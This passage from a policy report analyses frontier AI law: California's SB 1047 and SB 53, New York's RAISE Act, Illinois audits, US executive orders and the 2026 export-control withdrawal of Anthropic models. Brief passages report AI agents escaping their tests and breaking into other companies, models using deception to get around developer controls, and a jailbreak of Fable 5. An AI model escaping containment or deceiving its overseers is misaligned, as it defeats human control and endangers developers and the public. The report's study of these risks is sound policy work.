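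If the exclusions are as broad as some lawyers think, the EU can regulate a model that the public uses but not a more capable one that its developer is still testing on computers with a route to the internet. One good reason to exempt tests is that a company cannot learn whether a model is dangerous without trying to make it do dangerous things, and heavy penalties for what it finds would discourage it from looking. But Hugging Face and the other three companies had no say in how securely developers ran these tests. Legislators could protect both interests by letting developers choose what to test but requiring them to contain the tests, which is close to what the Commission has already been asking about.

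## California's frontier law and the states that followed

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect in January 2026, after Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill. It applies to developers from the moment they start training a large enough model, and the largest developers must tell the state what dangers they see in using such models in-house. It therefore covers powerful models that a developer uses only inside the company, which the EU's AI Act may not. In most other respects, SB 53 demands less than the EU's law. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, but the state does not set a standard for what a good framework contains. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws.

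### SB 1047, the bill that failed

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Under the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), the bill covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and the computing power cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The two figures coincide at a price of one dollar per 10^18 operations:

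$100 million ÷ 10^26 FLOP = $1 per 10^18 FLOP

If the price of computing halved, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would cost $50 million and fall outside the bill, which would then cover only runs above 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The cost test would therefore have raised the effective compute threshold as computing got cheaper, without anyone having to review it. However, an efficient model could be as dangerous as an expensive one.

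Before training began, the developer had to secure the model against theft, be able to shut it down promptly and write a safety protocol. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. From 2026 an independent auditor would check the developer's compliance every year. The developer had 72 hours to report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General. A new Board of Frontier Models would approve updates to the compute thresholds and the auditing rules.

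The bill's central standard was "reasonable care", the test courts apply in ordinary negligence cases, rather than a guarantee that a model was safe. A court would consider the quality of a developer's protocol, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with those of similar developers. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, those limits would be $100 million and $300 million. The Attorney General could also seek damages and court orders.

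### Start-ups and open-weight models

Meta and Google told lawmakers that the bill would damage AI development in California, and more than 130 start-up founders signed a letter warning that it could "kill California tech", according to LAist's *Why Silicon Valley wants to kill this AI bill*. Supporters answered that hardly any start-ups spend $100 million on training a model. The campaign page *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* states that most AI start-ups would have few or no new duties.

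That answer is sound for direct duties, but start-ups also depend on models that larger companies give away. Meta argued that developers would stop releasing open-weight models if they feared being held responsible for everything other people did with them. The bill's text partly supports this. The duty of reasonable care extended to copies of a model, including copies combined with other software, and the safety protocol had to address modifications made after training. A company that fine-tuned someone else's model became responsible as a developer only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations, costing more than $10 million.

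Some of the fears exceeded what the bill required. The shutdown duty applied only to copies that the developer controlled, so developers would not have had to recall models from other people's computers. They could also openly release any model that they had tested and reasonably judged to pose an acceptable risk. Meta's largest Llama 3 model was well below the bill's threshold. The bill would have discouraged the open release of later, larger models that might help someone cause mass casualties, and this was part of its purpose.

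Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the software company Databricks, predicted that if the bill passed, foreign open models, probably Chinese ones, would overtake American ones within a year. Newsom vetoed it, and Chinese developers took the lead anyway, though their lead might have been larger had the bill become law. By December 2026 the best open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

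Among other critics, OpenAI wanted the federal government to handle AI safety, while Mozilla, Hugging Face and the research group EleutherAI objected to vague definitions and to compute thresholds that would go out of date, as IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill* reports. Opponents interviewed by Fortune (2024) repeated the argument that the law should cover uses rather than models. Anthropic offered its support if several amendments were made, including dropping a proposed state division for frontier models. The final text replaced that division with the Board of Frontier Models.

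Wiener replied to the companies that the bill only required the safety testing they had already promised in public, KQED reported. Their promises to the White House and at international summits were voluntary, and he pointed out that nobody knew who would run these companies in five years or what pressure for profit they would face. This is a good argument for making the tests compulsory, but it doesn't justify the liability, the audits or the board, which went well beyond anything the companies had promised.

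### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Newsom (2024) gave two main objections in his veto message of 29 September 2024. He argued that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, while smaller specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored where a model was used, so strict standards would apply to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them.

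He was open to regulating frontier models. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and accepted that California might have to act alone if Congress did nothing. But he wanted any such law to be based on empirical evidence about where AI systems and their capabilities were heading.

Newsom's two objections are in tension, since one implies that the bill covered too few models and the other that it burdened too many harmless uses. Both apply equally to SB 53, which he signed exactly a year later, because it also covers only models above 10^26 FLOP and ignores how people use them. The main difference is that SB 53 imposes lighter duties, which suggests that the duties contributed more to the veto than he acknowledged in his message.

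### The expert report of June 2025

Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley to propose a better approach. Li, a computer scientist, had opposed SB 1047, while two other AI pioneers, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, had supported it. The report they led, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), set out principles and took no position on any particular bill.

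The California Report on Frontier AI Policy accepts a broader range of evidence than the veto message did, including modelling, simulations, adversarial tests and comparisons with other industries, as well as harm that has already happened. It notes that people can predict a nuclear weapon would do extensive damage without watching one explode. The report also advises lawmakers to concentrate on marginal risk, meaning danger beyond what people already face from older technology such as search engines. For hazards where the evidence is still thin, it recommends rules that produce more of it.

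The main such rule requires transparency. In a 2024 index, 14 major developers averaged 34% for openness about training data, 31% for how they reduce risks and 15% for their models' effects on the world. A company with a low score may still be careful, but outsiders know too little to tell. The report cites the tobacco industry as a warning of what can happen when companies withhold their own research on risks, though it adds that AI companies do not necessarily have the same motives.

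Developers can disclose only what they have looked for. Bommasani and colleagues therefore summarise their approach as "trust but verify", in which outside researchers do much of the verifying. Many companies forbid such testing in their terms of service, and a researcher who finds a flaw may lose access to the model. Bommasani and colleagues discuss a safe harbour, a legal protection for people who test models in good faith, like the one for cybersecurity researchers.

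For incident reports, the authors recommend starting with a tightly defined set of harms, so that trivial cases do not overwhelm officials, and widening it with experience. They expect the cost to companies to be low, because a developer has to report only when something goes wrong. The cost to government can be considerable. Estimates for the federal agency that handles mandatory reports of cyber incidents run to billions of dollars over ten years. Experience with vaccines also shows that many people fail to report adverse reactions even when the law requires it.

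The report treats a training-compute threshold as a first filter at best. It is more critical of thresholds based on company size. DeepSeek showed that a small firm can build a very influential model, and Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI are fairly small by number of employees. A size threshold can also catch a huge company in another industry that is only trying out AI. Whatever measure lawmakers choose, the report recommends that they consider how early a developer can know whether it is covered, how easy the measure is to determine, and whether outsiders can check it.

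### Who SB 53 covers

Wiener used the report as the basis for SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, belong to it or share an owner with it.

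Three invented companies show how the tests work together. Alder is a start-up with plenty of investors' money and few customers. Birch is a supermarket chain that has fine-tuned an open-weight frontier model to answer shoppers' questions. Cedar is a small AI laboratory that belongs to a large industrial group. Cedar used 8 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training and 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, both of which count.

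| Company | Compute it used | Revenue with affiliates | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 2 × 10^26 FLOP | $80 million | Frontier developer |
| Birch | 10^22 FLOP | $30 billion | Not covered |
| Cedar | 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP | $4 billion | Large frontier developer |

Birch shows why the law needs both a revenue test and a compute test. Its revenue alone would put it in the top tier. The model it modified took more than 10^26 FLOP in total, but the statute defines a frontier developer by the compute the company itself has used. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore does not make a company a frontier developer, and the EU guidelines treat it similarly. Cedar could not avoid the law's requirements by keeping the laboratory in a separate subsidiary. Alder would become a large frontier developer at the start of the year after its revenue passed $500 million, so it would have some warning.

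Combining the tests resolves half of the expert report's objection to measuring companies by size, because a company that only dabbles in AI will never train a model at 10^26 FLOP. It does not resolve the other half, because Alder would have only the lighter duties even if its model were the most dangerous in the world. The legislature acknowledged in the statute's findings that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and that another law may then be necessary.

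The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups criticized the bill in a joint letter, quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), arguing that regulation should depend on a model's risk and not its developer's size. Large companies have an interest in seeing their smaller competitors bear the same costs, but the letter relied on the governor's own experts and its point is fair.

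### What developers have to do

| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers only |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | No duty | Publish it, follow it and review it every year |
| Report on each new model | Basic facts such as intended uses, languages and restrictions | Summaries of risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
| Models used in-house | No regular reports | Summaries of risk assessments to the state, normally every three months |
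| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No further duty |
| False statements | None about catastrophic risk | None about compliance with the framework |
| Whistleblowers | No retaliation or gagging contracts | An anonymous channel inside the company |

All these duties concern catastrophic risk, which the statute defines narrowly. It covers only single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaped the control of its developer or user. Information that people could easily find elsewhere does not count, nor does a fall in a company's share price. The law does not cover bias, disinformation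 or copyright, which all feature in the EU's rules.

The safety framework must describe how the company decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. It must also cover the risk that a model used in-house gets around the company's oversight. The statute leaves most of the substance to the company, but the company must then comply with what it has written. If Cedar promises in its framework that outside biologists will test every new model, and then releases one without that testing, it has broken the law. If it promises only to consult outside experts "where appropriate", the same release is probably legal.

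This gives companies a reason to promise little, and the law cannot make them promise more. Publication partly counters that incentive because customers, journalists and rivals can compare the frameworks. A company that weakens its own framework must also publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so it cannot quietly drop a promise. Anthropic, the only major developer on the committee's list of supporters, argued that without such a law developers might cut back on safety and disclosure to compete.

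Whistleblower protection is part of the same scheme. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said that in 2022 he saw Microsoft deploy an early version of an OpenAI model to a few thousand users in India without the approval that internal safety rules required. Many older protections cover only reports of illegal conduct, and breaking a company's own rules is often legal. Because SB 53 makes a large developer's framework binding, an employee who reports a breach of it is reporting a breach of the law. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a penalty such as dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway.

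The whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. Lawmakers removed contractors from the bill, which excluded many of the outside testers whom companies hire to look for dangerous behaviour. Other employees must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

### Fines

The statute caps fines at $1 million per violation, with the amount depending on severity, and only the Attorney General can sue for them. The United States Studies Centre instead gives a maximum of $10 million for repeated violations, which was the highest figure in an earlier version of the bill.

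The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, and 0.01% for one with $10 billion. The European Commission can impose fines of up to 3%. Fines for several violations could add up, and a company publicly found to have broken its own safety rules might lose more from customers leaving than from the fines. Still, a $1 million fine is unlikely to make a large developer delay a valuable product.

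The penalty clause also covers only large frontier developers. Alder must report incidents and tell the truth about catastrophic risk, but the clause sets no fine for failing to do either. Its employees can sue over retaliation, but the Attorney General would need a basis in some other law to enforce the reporting and truthfulness duties.

### How the law tries to protect innovation

The law's main concession to industry is that developers do not need permission to release a model. A company may publish its report on a new model when it releases the model, and the system card that most large developers already write is enough if it contains the required information. The law imposes no waiting period, shutdown requirement or general duty of reasonable care. A developer can therefore release an open-weight model without becoming liable under this law for what other people make from it, which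 removes the objection that Meta pressed hardest against SB 1047. The trade groups still wanted the text to state that a developer has no duties for models that unconnected companies have substantially modified.

The law also tries to prevent duplication. Cities and counties may not add their own rules on catastrophic risk from frontier developers. The state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, can accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting standard in place of California's. Companies may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish if they explain what kind of information they removed and why.

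CalCompute, carried over from SB 1047, is the statute's most direct attempt to promote research. It would be a public cloud-computing cluster, preferably at the University of California, for researchers who cannot afford the computing power that large developers have. Without it, universities would struggle to study the most capable models independently. The statute only sets up a group of 14 unpaid members to plan the cluster, estimate its cost and report by 1 January 2027, and even this depends on the legislature providing money. The group dissolves after delivering its report, and any benefit to start-ups or universities will depend on later budgets.

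By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer to keep up with the technology. It has to consider whether companies can know their status early and whether outsiders can check it, two criteria that come from the expert report. Earlier versions of the bill let the Attorney General change the scope by regulation. Under the final law the department only advises, so changing the 10^26 FLOP threshold or the $500 million line requires a new act of the legislature. This gives companies predictability, but the public depends on lawmakers to act on the advice.

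### New York's RAISE Act

Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's legislature had already passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that this version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million, the same two thresholds as SB 1047. Governor Kathy Hochul and the bill's sponsors then agreed to replace much of its text with language from SB 53.

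Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's law, it uses a $500 million revenue threshold and requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. The maximum fines are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any after that, a tenth of those in the original bill, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

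One of the two important differences that remain is the deadline for reporting a safety incident, which is 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. The trade groups had complained that even 15 days might be too short to establish the facts, but an early report can be brief, and California lets companies amend theirs later. A developer that operates in both states will have to meet New York's deadline for any incident that both laws cover, so 72 hours may become the national limit in practice.

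New York has also put a regulator in charge of its law. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write detailed rules, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and developers must file disclosures with the state. The office could make the duties clearer or stricter without new legislation. By November 2026 the state had opened registration for large developers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California has no equivalent office; its Office of Emergency Services collects reports but cannot specify what a framework should contain.

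### Illinois and mandatory audits

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). California and New York do not require independent audits of developers' compliance.

One version of California's SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2030. According to the drafts on CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), the auditor would have checked whether the company had substantially followed its own safety protocol, listed any serious failures and sent a summary to the Attorney General. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had chosen 2030 to give the small AI auditing industry time to grow. Lawmakers then removed the audit requirement to address opponents' concerns.

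An audit of this kind tests whether a company kept the promises in its framework, not whether its model is safe, so a company that promises little can pass easily. Audits would still fill a gap in California's scheme. A company may promise extensive tests before release and report in its published summary that it carried them out, but outsiders cannot confirm this unless an employee speaks up. An auditor with access to internal records could check whether the tests took place.

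The best objection is that there may not be enough competent auditors. Experts who commented on the draft of the California report said outside evaluation was immature and lacked agreed standards. An auditor the developer chooses and pays also has a reason to be lenient, a familiar problem in financial accounting. Cost is a weaker objection. If an audit cost $2 million, a company with $500 million in revenue would spend 0.4% of its revenue on it.

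Illinois will start requiring audits two years earlier than California thought practical. The early audits may be poor, but an auditing industry is unlikely to develop until someone has to buy audits. California could also benefit if developers use one framework for the whole country, because auditors in Illinois would be checking the same promises that developers make in California.

### SB 53 in its first year

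Much of what SB 53 requires was common practice before it took effect. In its letter of support, Anthropic wrote that the bill would formalise practices that it and many others already followed, and named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as companies with similar safety frameworks. For these developers, the main change in January 2026 was that their published frameworks became legally binding. The law was most likely to change the behaviour of companies that had published less.

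Little official information is available yet about how well California's frontier law works. Incident reports and the summaries on in-house models are exempt from the state's public records law, and the first anonymised reports from the Office of Emergency Services and the Attorney General are due from January 2027. Until then, outsiders cannot tell whether developers have reported any critical incidents. A fine would be easier to notice because the Attorney General has to seek it in court, but the Attorney General appears to have brought no such case by early December 2026. The frontier law could lose much of its effect if the federal government succeeds in overriding state AI laws.

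SB 53 quite possibly did not require OpenAI or Anthropic to report anything to California after agents escaped from their tests in July 2026. The law's reporting rule applies to critical incidents, in which someone dies or is injured after a theft of model parameters or a loss of control, or a catastrophic risk comes true. As far as is publicly known, the break-ins at Hugging Face and the other companies caused no such harm. An incident is also critical if a model uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to get around controls, in a way that clearly raises the risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour. Lawyers could argue over whether exploiting a software flaw is deception and over what the tests were for.

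SB 1047 would probably have covered these incidents. Its definition of a safety incident included a model acting on its own without a user's request, and a critical failure of technical controls, as long as the event demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. In SB 53, lawmakers narrowed several categories to cases that result in harm, in line with the expert report's advice to begin with a short list. The July break-ins are a good argument for lengthening the list, since an escape that injures nobody may be the only warning officials get. But the yearly review covers only who has to comply, so nobody is obliged to reconsider which incidents developers must report.

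## Pre-release testing and pre-emption in US federal policy

The United States has no federal law that places safety duties on developers of general-purpose models. Presidents have instead used executive orders, which direct federal agencies and which the next president can quickly revoke. Joe Biden used one in 2023 to make developers report on their largest models. Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025 and then tried to stop states from regulating AI. In June 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model showed how well AI could find software flaws, he ordered agencies to set up voluntary testing of the most capable models before release. Ten days later, his administration forced Anthropic to withdraw two models.

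### Biden's reporting order and its revocation

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), on 30 October 2023. It required developers to report information to the federal government but not to ask for permission. Section 4.2 applied to companies that were training, or planned to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. They had to report their plans, how they protected the model's parameters from theft, and how the model performed in adversarial tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23 operations.

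Companies also had to report any computing cluster with a peak speed of 10^20 operations per second. At 40% of that speed, such a cluster would complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about a month:

10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 10^20) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 29 days

Biden based these duties on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry and collect information from it for national defence. He therefore did not need a new law from Congress, but any president could end the duties.

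Trump had campaigned on a promise to repeal the order, which he called dangerous and said hindered innovation, and he revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The reporting duties seem unlikely to have hindered much. Kumar and Manning counted only two publicly available models above 10^26 FLOP three months later, and a company that can fund such a training run can also pay for the reporting. Supporters of the repeal could more reasonably worry that reporting would lead to stricter rules.

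Alongside the order, Anthropic and OpenAI had voluntarily agreed to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology access to major new models for testing before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements left out some frontier developers and did not provide for public reporting of the tests.

### The argument against fifty different laws

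The Trump administration's other aim was pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. It argued mainly that following differing state rules costs more than following a single national rule, and that start-ups suffer most.

Suppose that complying with one state's AI law costs a company $100,000 a year in legal advice and paperwork, whatever its size. Complying with fifty unrelated state laws would cost $5 million a year, which is 50% of revenue for a company with $10 million in annual revenue but 0.05% for one with $10 billion. A single national law that cost as much to follow as one state law would take 1% of the smaller company's revenue.

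The total is much lower if states copy one another. If each law after the first adds only $5,000, because it repeats the first with small changes, the company pays:

$100,000 + 49 × $5,000 = $345,000

California, New York and Illinois have largely done this with their frontier laws. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington research centre CSIS, found that the states' strictest proposals failed while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. These laws also place most of their duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The argument about small companies is stronger against state laws on how businesses use AI, for instance in hiring, because those can apply to firms of any size.

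In the legislative framework it published in March 2026, the White House also argued that states should not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that affects foreign policy and national security, as Biometric Update reports. States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children's safety. The interstate argument is a fair one for models in particular, because a developer normally trains one model for the whole country, so a California rule can affect people in Ohio who have no vote in California.

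States reply that they act because Congress has not. Newsom accepted this reasoning even when he vetoed SB 1047. In 2025, Congress also considered banning state AI laws without passing a national law to replace them. The argument against a patchwork of state laws supports a national law better than it supports such a ban.

### Attempts to block state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on most state AI laws. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) says the moratorium would have replaced those laws "with essentially nothing". The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it from the bill. Trump then wanted a similar block in the annual defence bill, but Republicans in Congress left it out in December (*Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*).

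On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). It directed the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. States on the list could lose some federal broadband money. The order also asked White House advisers to draft a law for Congress that would override conflicting state laws. Morrison Foerster points out that the final version, unlike a leaked draft, limited what that law should override.

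An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and the law firm DWT (2025) said states would certainly challenge any concrete steps. The order did not deter the states with frontier laws. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later that month and its amended version in March 2026. California's law took effect in January, and Illinois's governor signed a frontier law in July. Colorado replaced its algorithmic discrimination law, which the order had criticised by name, with a lighter one. However, the original law was already controversial, so the order may not have been the cause.

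After Mythos, some members of Congress proposed federal duties for AI developers in exchange for pre-empting state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a draft published in June by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. It would require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, much as California does. It would also give a federal AI centre $100 million a year and the power to license independent auditors. In return, it would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models.

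Bullock, a lawyer who studies AI risk, calls this the best federal framework so far but opposes it as written. He thinks federal officials could do some things states cannot. For example, a cursory safety framework is enough for xAI to comply with California's law, but the Commerce Department could set a minimum standard for such frameworks. In Illinois, developers choose and pay their auditors, who may compete to be lenient. A federal licensing body could revoke the licences of lenient auditors.

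He objects to the breadth of the pre-emption. The draft defines development to include everything from choosing training objectives to deciding whether a model is safe enough to deploy. Courts would probably look at what a state law does, not just how it is worded. In 2012, the Supreme Court struck down a Californian ban on selling certain meat because the ban worked as an order to slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could regulate. A state law on child-safety features in chatbots might fail in the same way if companies could comply only by changing how they train their models. Pre-emption would also stop states from responding to new dangers until 2029, and Congress might never return to the subject.

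In September, Senate negotiators were working on a stronger draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Congress appears to have passed none of these proposals by early December 2026, so the state laws stand.

### What Executive Order 14409 asks developers to do

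Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. In its opening section, he credited American leadership in AI to a refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation", and said that advanced AI also raised new national security concerns.

The order applies to "covered frontier models" but does not define them. It directs agencies to create classified tests of how well models can carry out or assist cyberattacks, and to choose the score at which a model is covered. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence agency, decides which models reach that score. Coverage does not depend on training compute, revenue or number of users.

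Such a test can catch a small, efficient model that a compute threshold would miss, but this one covers only cyber risk. The order would not cover a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking. Biden, by contrast, had set a special threshold for biological models.

Agencies had 60 days to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. It would let a developer ask the government whether a model is covered and, if so, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The government and the developer would choose these partners together. The order's concern with rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities suggests that the purpose is to let defenders find and fix flaws in their software before attackers can use the same model.

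The order allows the government access to a model up to 30 days before its release to trusted partners. It sets no period between the partners' access and the public's, though many news reports described it as a 30-day review before public release. If a developer plans to give a model to a group of banks on 1 September, the government may have it from 2 August, while the public might get it in October or never. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order also does not define "trusted partner", so the government and a few companies could keep a model among themselves indefinitely. A model that its developer uses only in-house would never trigger the access period, because the period depends on a planned release.

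Section 3(c) of Trump's order states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Just Security argues that Trump could not lawfully have created such a requirement anyway, because the order does not rely on any statute that would allow it.

| | Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Executive Order 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
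| Which models | More than 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for biological models | Those that reach a secret score on tests of cyber capability |
| What developers do | Report plans, security measures and test results | Give the government access for up to 30 days |
| Binding on developers | Yes | No |
| Legal basis for developers' duties | Defense Production Act | None cited |

The Congressional Research Service warned that the voluntary design could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part or if 30 days was too short to find the risks. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, approved of the structure but wanted it to be mandatory. Companies had reason to welcome the 30-day period, since an earlier outline had given the government 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

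### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. On 12 June, the Commerce Department directed the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationalities in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

According to Digital Applied's *Fable 5 & Mythos Hit US Export Controls* (2026), the directive was an "is informed" letter under the Export Control Reform Act. The department uses such letters to tell one company that it needs a licence to export a particular item, without first publishing a general rule. Export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner in California as an export to that person's country, which explains the directive's reach. The law firm Greenberg Traurig knew of no earlier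 case in which export-control powers were used this way.

The letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it believed officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. As the company understood it, the method amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. The company argued that applying this standard for recalls to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

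Anthropic had reason to play down the problem, and the government has not published evidence that would let outsiders judge how serious it was. Anthropic said the US government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. If so, officials either missed the weakness or did not consider it serious until the model was on sale.

Customers lost access to the models without warning because of an export control meant to keep the technology out of foreign hands. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that developers' automated work stopped partway through and that companies hurried to switch to rival models, with some American customers moving to cheaper Chinese ones.

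The government allowed a partial return of Mythos 5 two weeks later. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had worked with the government to address the risks. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models were back on 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). They had been unavailable to most customers for almost three weeks.

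### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 openly, but on 26 June it offered only a limited preview, at the government's request. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the preview launched with around 20 partners, that the government had to approve each one, and that OpenAI had not expected these restrictions. OpenAI said it had agreed as a short-term step and did not want this kind of process to become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from the people who needed them. The government cleared the model for broad release on 8 July.

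The agencies reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. Writing in mid-October in *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) still could not tell which models it covered, who was allowed to read it, or whether it restricted sharing models with other governments. In early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about it, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

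### Whether this amounts to licensing

In a licensing system, a company may not sell a product until an authority approves it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the administration now has the equivalent, because it decides which standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can have it. According to the paper, no single step created the system, but after June every developer knew what the government could do to a company that displeased it, so requests backed by that threat are not voluntary.

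Critics on the right agree with the left-leaning Center for American Progress. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute, in *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), called the vetting "not voluntary at all". The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) said the treatment of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 proved a prediction its author had made when Trump signed the order.

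The administration plausibly wanted to see new models without having to approve them. Washington Technology read the 30-day limit and the disclaimer that way, and OpenAI described its own case as cooperation. The export controls did not legally contradict the order, though the Center for American Progress calls them a stark contradiction of it. The disclaimer limits only what section 3 authorises, and section 5 preserves agencies' powers under other laws, such as export control.

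Anthropic launched its models without waiting for approval and then had to withdraw them. This is closer to a product recall than to licensing, even though the letter took the form of a licence requirement. OpenAI, by contrast, held back GPT-5.6 after it was finished until officials agreed to its release, which is how licensing works in practice. Licensing therefore describes the GPT-5.6 case well, but whether it describes US policy in general depends largely on a framework that is not public.

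Formal licensing would in some ways have been easier on the companies. An applicant for an ordinary licence can usually read the criteria, expect a decision with reasons and appeal to a court, whereas Anthropic got a letter on a Friday evening without detailed reasons. Some people in the industry had begun to miss Biden's approach, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), and both Anthropic and OpenAI were asking the administration for a set procedure. Anthropic supports letting the government block unsafe models if the power is based on a statute and the process is transparent and fair. The Center for American Progress would let the executive restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure and review by the courts.

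### What secrecy does to predictability

A developer can know its revenue and training compute in advance, but not its model's score on a secret test. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that developers face further uncertainty because the administration itself did not seem to know in June what safeguards would satisfy it.

Uncertainty about the length of a review can cost a company more than a known delay. A start-up that spends $6 million a month and earns nothing until it launches its model must set aside $6 million for a review known to take 30 days. If the review could take up to 90 days, it must keep $18 million available, even if officials finish in 30. A large developer can absorb this more easily, and its executives can telephone the officials in charge. Just Security expects such a system to favour insiders for that reason, and quotes a law firm advising companies to approach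 agencies early to position themselves for trusted-partner status.

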